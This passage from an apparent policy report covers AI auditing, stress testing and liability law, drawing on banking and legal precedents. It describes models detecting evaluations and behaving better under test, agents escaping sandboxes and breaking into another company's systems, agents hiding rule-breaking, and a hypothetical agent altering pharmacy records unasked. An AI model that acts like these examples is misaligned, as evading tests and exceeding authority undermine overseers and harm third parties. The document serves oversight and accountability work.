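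The best evidence for a remedy comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. For two years, the economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system with several changes:

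- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

The remaining factories still chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of the factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives affected their reporting more than character did.

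Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its power but tended to save these penalties for extreme cases, so the dirtiest plants were most at risk from honest reports.

The changes came as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. AI audits also lack a simple measurement that a second engineer can check. A second team could rerun a test for dangerous capabilities, but it might reasonably disagree with the first about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is a start, but doing this regularly and at random would be better.

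Having the government assign verifiers to developers would also remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on. The government could preserve some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose findings are confirmed when another team repeats their work. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate rather than to please developers.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI that the industry would fund. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

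Such a body would ease the client-pays problem because no company could choose its examiner or withhold the fee after a bad report. The industry as a whole could still pressure it, especially in AI. FINRA has thousands of members, and most of them matter little to its budget. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, any one of them could threaten to leave and take a fifth of its income. Membership would therefore have to be compulsory.

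FINRA's record also shows the limits of such a body. Its examiners and those of its predecessor visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage many times without exposing his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advice business outside FINRA's authority. An AI body that could examine products but not internal research would have a similar gap. Like the nuclear operators' institute, an AI body would also need a public agency above it that could act when members resisted.

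### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only send prompts to a finished model can find some dangerous behaviour, but cannot tell whether the weights are secure or whether managers ignored a warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, therefore proposes that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. It sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Brundage runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, so he has an interest in the field's growth, but the paper acknowledges that the highest levels are not yet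 practical.

In practice, a useful audit needs at least four kinds of access:

| Access | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model with and without safeguards | What a thief could do with the weights, and how much the safeguards help |
| Complete test results and logs | Whether the company left out bad results or missed a warning |
| Security systems and internal tools | Whether the controls work outside the written policy |
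| Private interviews with staff | Disagreements and shortcuts that documents leave out |

The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The company could impose narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report. That compromise seems sensible, since each extra person with access to the weights creates another possible way for them to be stolen. But a regulator should be suspicious when the limits cover systems that failed in an earlier incident.

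### Are there enough auditors?

The bill was evidently written with a shortage of IVOs in mind. The duty to retain one would begin a year after the government first licensed an IVO with room for a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

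METR has assigned six people to Anthropic. Similar teams at six developers would need 36 people with comparable skills, not counting anyone to repeat their work. Specialists could do some of the testing, since the bill lets an IVO subcontract to a biosecurity laboratory, for example, while remaining responsible for the result. But many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. A strict independence rule would exclude some of these people, while a loose one would let them judge former colleagues. Waiting periods and bans on holding shares in AI companies may be more practical than looking for experts with no ties to the industry.

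A shortage also weakens the threat of revoking a licence. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm. If only two IVOs could assess a frontier developer, revoking one licence would likewise leave the other IVO with a monopoly. The government could plan for this by keeping some capacity to test models itself, perhaps at CAISI, and by suspending a verifier from one kind of work before revoking its whole licence.

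## Stress tests

A stress test puts a company's controls through a crisis that the tester has designed, whereas an audit mostly shows how they work in ordinary conditions. Banking has one of the best-documented records of stress testing, because supervisors have regularly tested large banks against hypothetical recessions since 2009.

### How a bank stress test works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders. Losses use up capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can survive a bad year and still repay its depositors. Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes how supervisors check whether a bank has enough. A typical test with published results has five steps:

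1. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as two years of high unemployment and falling house prices.
2. Each bank supplies detailed data about its loans and investments.
3. The supervisor's model estimates what the bank would lose and earn in that scenario.
4. The supervisor compares the remaining capital with a pass mark and publishes the result.
5. A bank that falls short has to find more capital, usually by selling shares or by keeping profits it would have paid to shareholders.

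Suppose a bank has $7bn of capital and $100bn of assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily. In the stress test's scenario, it loses $9bn and earns $4bn, which leaves $2bn of capital, or 2% of its weighted assets. If the pass mark is 4%, the bank has to raise another $2bn.

American supervisors also judge how well a bank plans for trouble, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan because of weaknesses in its planning, even though the bank had enough capital to pass.

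### The 2009 American test

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies began testing the 19 largest American banks. According to Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), these banks held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, and more than 150 specialists worked on the tests. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimates how the banks would fare in a recession deeper than most forecasters expected.

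| Result in the harsher scenario | Figure |
|---|---|
| Losses over two years | $599.2bn |
| Share of all loans lost | 9.1% |
| Banks short of capital | 10 of 19 |
| Total shortfall at the end of 2008 | $185bn |
| Amount still to raise in May 2009 | $74.6bn |

The projected loss rate on loans was higher than American banks had suffered in any two years of the Great Depression. The shortfall shrank by May because some banks had already sold assets or strengthened their capital, and their earnings at the start of the year were better than the scenario assumed. Banks that still fell short had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out.

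GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) found that nine of the ten banks raised the money privately. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed money from the Treasury. Judge argues that supervisors were willing to run a demanding test because Congress had already provided $700bn, which the Treasury could use to rescue a bank that failed. Without that money, publishing a bad result could have started a run on a bank that nobody could save. The promise of a rescue was valuable even though the government hardly had to keep it, and the Treasury's programme for banks that failed the test made no investments.

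Critics at the time called the scenario too mild, and they were right about unemployment. The harsher scenario assumed an average rate of 8.9% in 2009, and the actual rate was 9.3%. But the banks' losses that year were mostly lower than projected, according to GAO, which compared them with half of the two-year projections. The banks lost 1.9% on ordinary mortgages, for example, compared with a projected 3.5% to 4.25%. They lost 10.1% on credit cards, just above the projected range. Because most losses were lower than projected, the banks still had enough capital despite the higher unemployment.

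### The record since 2009

In a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), Til Schuermann considers stress tests the main reason American banks now hold much more capital. Adjusted for inflation, their capital nearly tripled between 2006 and 2024, while their assets grew by a little over half.

As the tests became routine, they became easier to predict. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), found that banks' projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated. Supervisors therefore learned little new from the second test. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the Federal Reserve's core scenario had kept much the same structure for a decade.

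That repetition became a problem in 2023. The scenario again assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, but central banks were raising them sharply to fight inflation. Silicon Valley Bank failed that March, partly because higher rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank had grown too recently to be in the test, but the standard scenario would probably not have revealed its main weakness. Schuermann recommends three to five scenarios for each test.

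A lenient stress test can be worse than none. Before 2008, American law required regular stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed much of the country's mortgage debt. Both kept passing until the government had to take them over and eventually provide about $190bn in support. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen blame the failure on a scenario in which house prices fell too little and a model that the regulator never updated. Similarly, Ireland's two biggest banks passed a European stress test in 2010, four months before the country needed an international bailout.

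Banks also adjust their behavior to the test. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Marcia Millon Cornett and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks had higher capital ratios than other banks in the quarter that the Federal Reserve examined, but that the improvement reversed afterwards. Publishing the supervisor's model makes it easier for banks to adjust, because they can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates, but keeping it secret makes it harder for banks and the public to challenge a mistake.

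### Three levels of AI stress test

A stress test can target an AI model, the company that runs it, or the services that depend on it. The pass marks below are only illustrations.

| Level | Scenario | Measure | Pass mark | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule | Share of runs in which it breaks the rule or hides what it did | No serious breach in 3,000 varied runs | The developer fixes and retests the model, which meanwhile gets fewer tools and closer supervision |
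| Company: stolen model | Someone with a staff login begins copying the weights | Time until security staff cut the connection | One hour, with less than 1% of the weights gone | The company may not train a more capable model until it passes a repeat test |
| Company: agent outside its authority | An agent in an internal test reaches a forbidden system | Time until someone with the power to stop it does so | 15 minutes, at any hour | The company suspends that kind of test |
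| Company: emergency shutdown | A released model turns out to have a dangerous flaw | Time to stop every copy, including those on other companies' servers | Four hours | The company may not take on new customers until it passes |
| Society | Attackers use AI against several hospitals at once, or a model that many banks share stops working | Hours without essential services | Emergency care never stops, and payments resume the same day | Hospitals and banks add backups, manual procedures or a second supplier |

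The figure of 3,000 runs comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate is probably below 0.1%. A model that faces similar pressure a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The runs also have to resemble real use, and making them realistic is much harder than doing many of them.

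The company tests cover people as well as software. In an unannounced drill, a tester plants a warning sign and times the response. OpenAI might have learned from such a drill, before the Hugging Face break-in, that its staff could overlook a warning sign. Drills could also help the developer in the running example judge its $50m precaution. If the new monitoring catches half of the planted escapes that the old controls missed, the claim that the precaution halves the risk becomes more plausible, though a real escape might take a route the drills didn't cover.

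Tests of society involve organisations that may have no influence over how a model works. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover if a cyberattack got past all their defences and damaged their main databases. It required 28 of them to carry out a recovery and provide evidence that it had worked. A test of AI failure could use the same design. In July 2024, a faulty update to one company's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks around the world. A widely used AI model could fail in a similar way. A hospital might rely on a second supplier as a backup without knowing that both suppliers use the same model. Testing many organisations together would be more likely to reveal this than testing the hospital alone.

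### British plans for finance

British lawmakers have pressed for AI stress tests in banking and insurance. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems, Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports.

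The Bank rejected the criticism but accepted much of the reasoning. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests are valuable and described three pieces of work. The Bank is analysing how different paths for AI could affect the economy and will use the results in its broader stress tests. It is adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. It is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they would all buy or sell together.

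The simulations address a danger that a test of one firm can miss. Suppose 20 funds could each survive a 5% fall in share prices, and each uses an AI agent that sells when prices drop by 3%. If all 20 sell at once, their sales could push prices down by 15%, even though every fund would have passed a test that assumed the others did nothing.

Breeden did not promise a separate AI test with a pass mark. Although she warned that the risks could increase rapidly, she thought that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. That may justify starting with exploratory work, but such work does not require firms to fix problems by a deadline.

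The FCA replied that its existing rules already cover AI, and emphasised supervision, sandboxes and live testing, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026). A sandbox is a controlled setting where a firm can try out a product. It can show whether a lending model treats applicants fairly, but it is a poor substitute for a stress test because it doesn't show what happens when many firms' systems fail together.

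The Treasury can bring companies that supply AI under the regulators' oversight by designating them "critical third parties". Designated suppliers have to test regularly whether they can keep important services running through severe disruption. The committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

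Another proposal is a common testing regime for the general-purpose models that British banks use. Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the government on AI in finance, reportedly submitted it to the technology department. The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* names the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier models, as the most likely tester. One good test could replace dozens of weaker ones by individual banks, which often know little about how an American supplier built its model. However, a mistake in that test would affect all the banks, and a bank using an approved model could still have no way to cope when the model stopped working.

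The AI Security Institute already stress-tests models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes repeated attempts by its experts to defeat safeguards against biological misuse. The experts found a general method of defeating the safeguards in every system they tested. The time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Time to failure is a useful measure because it can track progress even when no model fully passes. But the institute has no legal power to block a release, so a bad result leads to a fix only if the developer agrees.

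### When a model recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI model may similarly detect a test and behave better during it, even if no one programmed it to.

Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well do better. Recognising a test also affects how models behave. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

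The effect on a result can be large. If a model breaks a rule in a share *d* of real cases, recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, the tester will observe a failure rate of

observed rate = *d* × (1 − *r*)

With *d* at 10% and *r* at 80%, the tester measures only 2%, so the model would pass if the limit were 3%. The tester could correct the result by dividing it by 1 − *r*, but *r* is hard to estimate because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

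Some good results are difficult to interpret because models can recognise that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But when asked, two of the models could tell the tests from real work. Building tests from records of real use makes them harder to recognise. Testers can also compare the results with how the model behaves after release, though by then customers are exposed to any failure.

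### Scenarios that nobody writes

A stress test can only show how well an organisation handles the scenarios in it, so OpenAI's own checks of its isolated environment missed the flaws that its agents later used. Reverse stress tests partly address this limitation because participants start from a disaster and work out how it could happen. Schuermann cites a European Central Bank exercise in which banks identify geopolitical events that could cost them three percentage points of capital. An AI developer could assume that a thief already has its weights and ask staff in different teams how the thief got them. They may think of a route that the security team overlooked.

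A stress test with the right scenario is still not enough if nobody acts on the result. In 2019 the American health department had hundreds of officials act out a response to an imagined pandemic that killed 110 million people worldwide. The exercise exposed critical weaknesses, but too little changed before COVID-19 arrived. Van Loo uses this case in *Stress Testing Governance* to argue that stress tests outside banking too often lack transparency, outside oversight and imagination. Organisations that design their own tests tend to hide their failures, because a bad result embarrasses the people in charge. He wants tests to be compulsory where failure would greatly harm society, with outsiders involved at least in the most important cases.

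### What could take the place of capital

The choice of scenario matters more in stress tests for AI than in those for banks. A bank that fails a test has to raise capital, which protects it against almost any kind of loss. An extra $1bn raised for a housing crash can also cover losses from fraud or a lawsuit, so even a test with the wrong scenario leaves the bank safer. Most AI safeguards are much more specific. A filter that blocks requests about weapons, for example, does not stop a thief from copying the model's weights.

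The closest equivalent may be the ability to stop a system quickly and manage without it, which helps after many kinds of failure. British financial rules already include a pass mark of this kind. Since March 2025, banks have had to keep disruption to each important service within a limit they set themselves, even in severe but plausible scenarios. A supervisor could set similar limits on the disruption from losing an AI model. These limits would help less if thieves had already copied the model, or if the harm was over before anyone noticed it.

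Judge's point about the $700bn also applies to AI. If a model that runs thousands of hospital systems fails a test, withdrawing it could harm patients, so a supervisor with no replacement ready might prefer an easier test. Hospitals therefore need backups before the test. Publishing details of a weakness could also help attackers, a problem that banks mostly did not have in 2009. The tester could publish the result at once and the details after the company has fixed the weakness.

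### Tests that cause harm

Stress tests can cause the accidents they are supposed to prevent. In 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had disabled some safety systems for the test, and the reactor exploded. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

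Realistic tests are hard to make safe. A model is less likely to recognise a test that gives it real tools and an internet connection, but it could also use them to harm people outside the test. A detailed copy of the internet on isolated machines is safer, though it costs more and can never be complete. Testers could start with the copy and add real connections one at a time, monitoring the test throughout and keeping a person on duty who can stop it. They should also check whether the task needs to be dangerous. For testing whether an agent respects its limits, a harmless forbidden file can work as well as a real company's server.

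## Civil liability: how a claim for AI harm works

When a stress test misses a danger or itself causes an accident, the victim's main remedy is a lawsuit. Victims can sue even if no regulator foresaw the accident or wrote a rule against it. But they have to connect a company's decisions to the injury, which is often harder with AI than with older products.

### One claim from injury to payment

Suppose a transport company tells an AI agent to arrange a late delivery of medicines. A start-up sells the agent, which runs on a frontier developer's model. When a pharmacy's computer rejects the delivery, the agent exploits a flaw in the software and changes several records, although nobody asked it to. A patient then gets the wrong dose and spends a month in hospital. She has never dealt with the transport company, the start-up or the developer.

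The patient's lawyer first has to decide whom to sue. She cannot sue the agent itself because the law treats AI as property, as Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026). The pharmacy's logs may show only that someone changed the records, and once she finds the other companies, each can blame the next. Many legal systems let her collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, which can then recover shares from the others. Contracts can also shift losses to another party. JPMorgan, for example, leaves the customer to bear an AI agent's losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Such a contract cannot take away the patient's claim because she did not sign it.

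If she sues for negligence, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Courts usually recognise a duty when carelessness could foreseeably injure someone, even a stranger. They are much less willing to recognise one when a stranger loses only money, so a café that lost trade because the pharmacy closed for a week would probably get nothing.

The duty would be harder to establish if a criminal had used the agent to break in. Courts have often refused to hold a maker responsible for another person's deliberate crime unless the maker should have foreseen it and guarded against it. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a discussion at RAND, a research organisation, about how this might change. Panellists thought victims of AI-assisted hacking could start to sue the AI's developers instead of the companies that failed to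 protect their data.

The patient must then prove that the defendant was careless or that its product was defective. She doesn't have to explain the model's weights to do this, and will find it easier to criticise a human decision, such as giving the agent more access than it needed or skipping a test for unauthorised behaviour. But the evidence is in the companies' files, so she depends on the court to make them hand it over.

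Causation may be the hardest step. If the companies kept the logs and the same version of the model, an expert could rerun the task many times with and without the missing safeguard. Suppose the safeguard stops the agent in 40% of the runs. The claimant would lose in most courts, because they require her to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If it stopped the agent in 60% of the runs, she would recover her full damages. A company may therefore pay nothing for leaving out a cheap safeguard that works less than half the time.

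When an agent plans its own steps and passes some to other agents, the developer, the seller and the user can all say they did not foresee the result, as Mukherjee and Chang also point out. They propose that courts examine the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of the human choices behind it. This could help, but it would still require good logs and expensive experts.

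An AI's autonomy may give its developer only a weak defense. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer can hardly claim that an agent entering another company's system was unforeseeable. In California, AB 316 has barred defendants since January 2026 from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove every other part of the claim.

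If the patient wins, the court awards money for her medical bills, lost wages and suffering. The companies may try to reduce the award by arguing that the pharmacy should have fixed its software. Whether that works depends on the country or, in the United States, on the state.

Most claims settle before a trial. Suppose both sides think the patient has a 60% chance of winning $300,000, and a trial would cost each side $80,000. Her expected award is $180,000, or $100,000 after trial costs, so she gains from any settlement above $100,000. The companies expect a trial to cost them $260,000 in total, so they gain from any settlement below that. They may offer more if she agrees to keep the evidence secret, but then the next victim has to gather it again.

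### Negligence and the Hand formula

Judges have a well-known formula for deciding whether someone was careless. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the *T.J. Hooper* decision about the tugs without radios, reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if

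B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents. The $50m precaution in the running example prevents $100m of expected harm, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. If it cost $150m, leaving it out would not be negligent, even though the total expected harm without it is $200m.

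To apply the formula, a court has to know which precautions were available, what they cost and how well they would have worked. Judges and juries rarely do the arithmetic and instead rely on experts, published standards and what other companies do. After a disaster, they may overestimate how obvious the danger was. A developer's own risk estimates would be useful evidence, but that gives the company a reason not to write them down.

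### Strict liability and the amount of activity

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and some scholars want to extend it to training or releasing frontier models. The rule leaves the company, rather than the court, to work out which precautions are worthwhile.

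If the developer can pay all the damages, it takes the precaution under either rule, to avoid being found negligent under negligence or to reduce its expected damages under strict liability. But how much it uses its model depends on the rule, as Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose the model earns $120m a year before these costs and benefits nobody else.

| Yearly result with the precaution | Negligence | Strict liability |
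|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $120m | $120m |
| Precaution | −$50m | −$50m |
| Expected damages | $0 | −$100m |
| Company's profit or loss | $70m | −$30m |

Society loses $30m a year from the model, but under a negligence rule the developer keeps running it because strangers bear the remaining risk. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to withdraw the model or use it less. A court could in theory find the developer negligent for running the model so much, but the judge would have to know what each use was worth.

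Strict liability can also discourage useful activity. If users gained another $100m that the developer could not charge for, society would be $70m better off with the model, but the developer would still lose $30m and withdraw it. A victim who expects full compensation may also take less care. This matters for a pharmacy that can update its own software, but hardly at all for the patient.

Product liability combines strict liability and negligence. Under American law, a maker is strictly liable when a product leaves the factory with an unintended flaw, such as a cracked wheel. Most AI claims concern design or warnings, because every copy of a model has the same problem. For design claims, many states require the victim to show that a safer design was practical, which resembles negligence. In California, however, once a plaintiff has shown that a design caused the injury, the maker may have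 to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

| Rule | What the court has to know | Effect on care | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Which precautions were available, their cost and how well they work | Adequate if the court sets the right standard | Often too much, since the company doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care |
| Strict liability | Whether the activity caused the harm | Adequate if victims sue and the company can pay | Lower, and sometimes too low if others share the benefits |
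| Product liability | Whether the product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Depends on how demanding the test for a defect is | Lower than under negligence if the company pays for defects it could not reasonably have avoided |

### The EU's new rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two systems will run side by side for about ten years. Developers often update their models, so courts may have to decide when an update turns an old model into a new product.

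Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software is now a product even if customers only use it through the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer. The patient could sue the start-up as the agent's manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a defective component, even if she isn't a customer of either. If both were outside the EU, she could also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

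The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning. The judge has a lot of discretion, because nobody has settled how reliably people are entitled to expect an AI agent to stay within its instructions.

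The directive makes it easier for the patient to prove her claim. Once she has presented enough evidence to make it plausible, she can ask the court to order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm. The AI Act's high-risk duties have been delayed until at least December 2027, so a breach of those duties cannot trigger the presumption before then.

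The court also presumes causation if it finds a defect and the damage is of the kind that defect typically causes. Claimants who still face excessive difficulty proving their case because the technology is complex only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it has to produce the evidence.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could become important for AI if developers argue that no existing test would have revealed a behaviour. EU countries may remove it for some products. A manufacturer that still controls its software can't avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale. Manufacturers also can't exclude liability by contract, or reduce it because a hacker or other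 third party contributed to the harm.

These rules have large gaps, however. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor the pharmacy could have used them. A customer whose AI agent wastes her savings would also have to rely on other law, as ActuIA notes, and so would a job applicant rejected by biased software. Free open-source software is exempt if supplied outside any commercial activity.

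### National laws and the withdrawn directive

Each EU country has to write the new rules into its own law, and many are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished on 3 November, with 12 countries under way and 13 showing little progress. It did not count Germany as finished, although Germany had published its law a week earlier. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

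The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficult proof, which helps claimants. Germany went further than the directive on evidence. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order suppliers, software providers and even market surveillance authorities to disclose documents when they are not parties to the case. An independent expert can also examine source code or training data without showing it to the other side. The patient could therefore get the developer's test records even if she sued only the start-up.

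The UK is outside the EU system, but Northern Ireland must adopt the directive. In October the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI as products in the UK too. Its final report is due in late 2027.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which dealt with claims based on fault and would have covered more kinds of harm. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies and victims of discrimination could have used it where national law gave them a claim. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

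Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act is a poor substitute for a liability law, because its fines do not go to victims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has himself suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

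Italy has filled part of the gap on its own. Since 30 September, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to seek disclosure, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the responsible party's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

### The American chatbot cases

The leading US cases concern people who died or became seriously ill after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot on the company's Character.AI service, which lets users talk to fictional characters. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive business practices.

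In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle this and several similar cases on undisclosed terms, so no jury weighed Garcia's evidence and no appeal court ruled on her legal arguments.

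The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions for suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is close to a Hand formula argument, because extending a precaution that a company has already built should impose little burden. The burden also includes any harm to suicidal users whom the chatbot cuts off, so the design of the block would matter.

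OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Raine broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It also claims he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. The causation argument may be stronger than the misuse argument, because it is foreseeable that a teenager would talk to a chatbot about suicide, and American law generally lets minors cancel contracts.

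In February 2026 a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August, nearly a year after the Raines sued, the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

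In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, which it expected to join the others. One is about a 15-year-old who killed himself, and two are about adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

One of the combined cases involves a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the federal suit continue despite the state suit. He reasoned that encouraging someone to harm others may raise different questions from encouraging self-harm. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible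 for either death.

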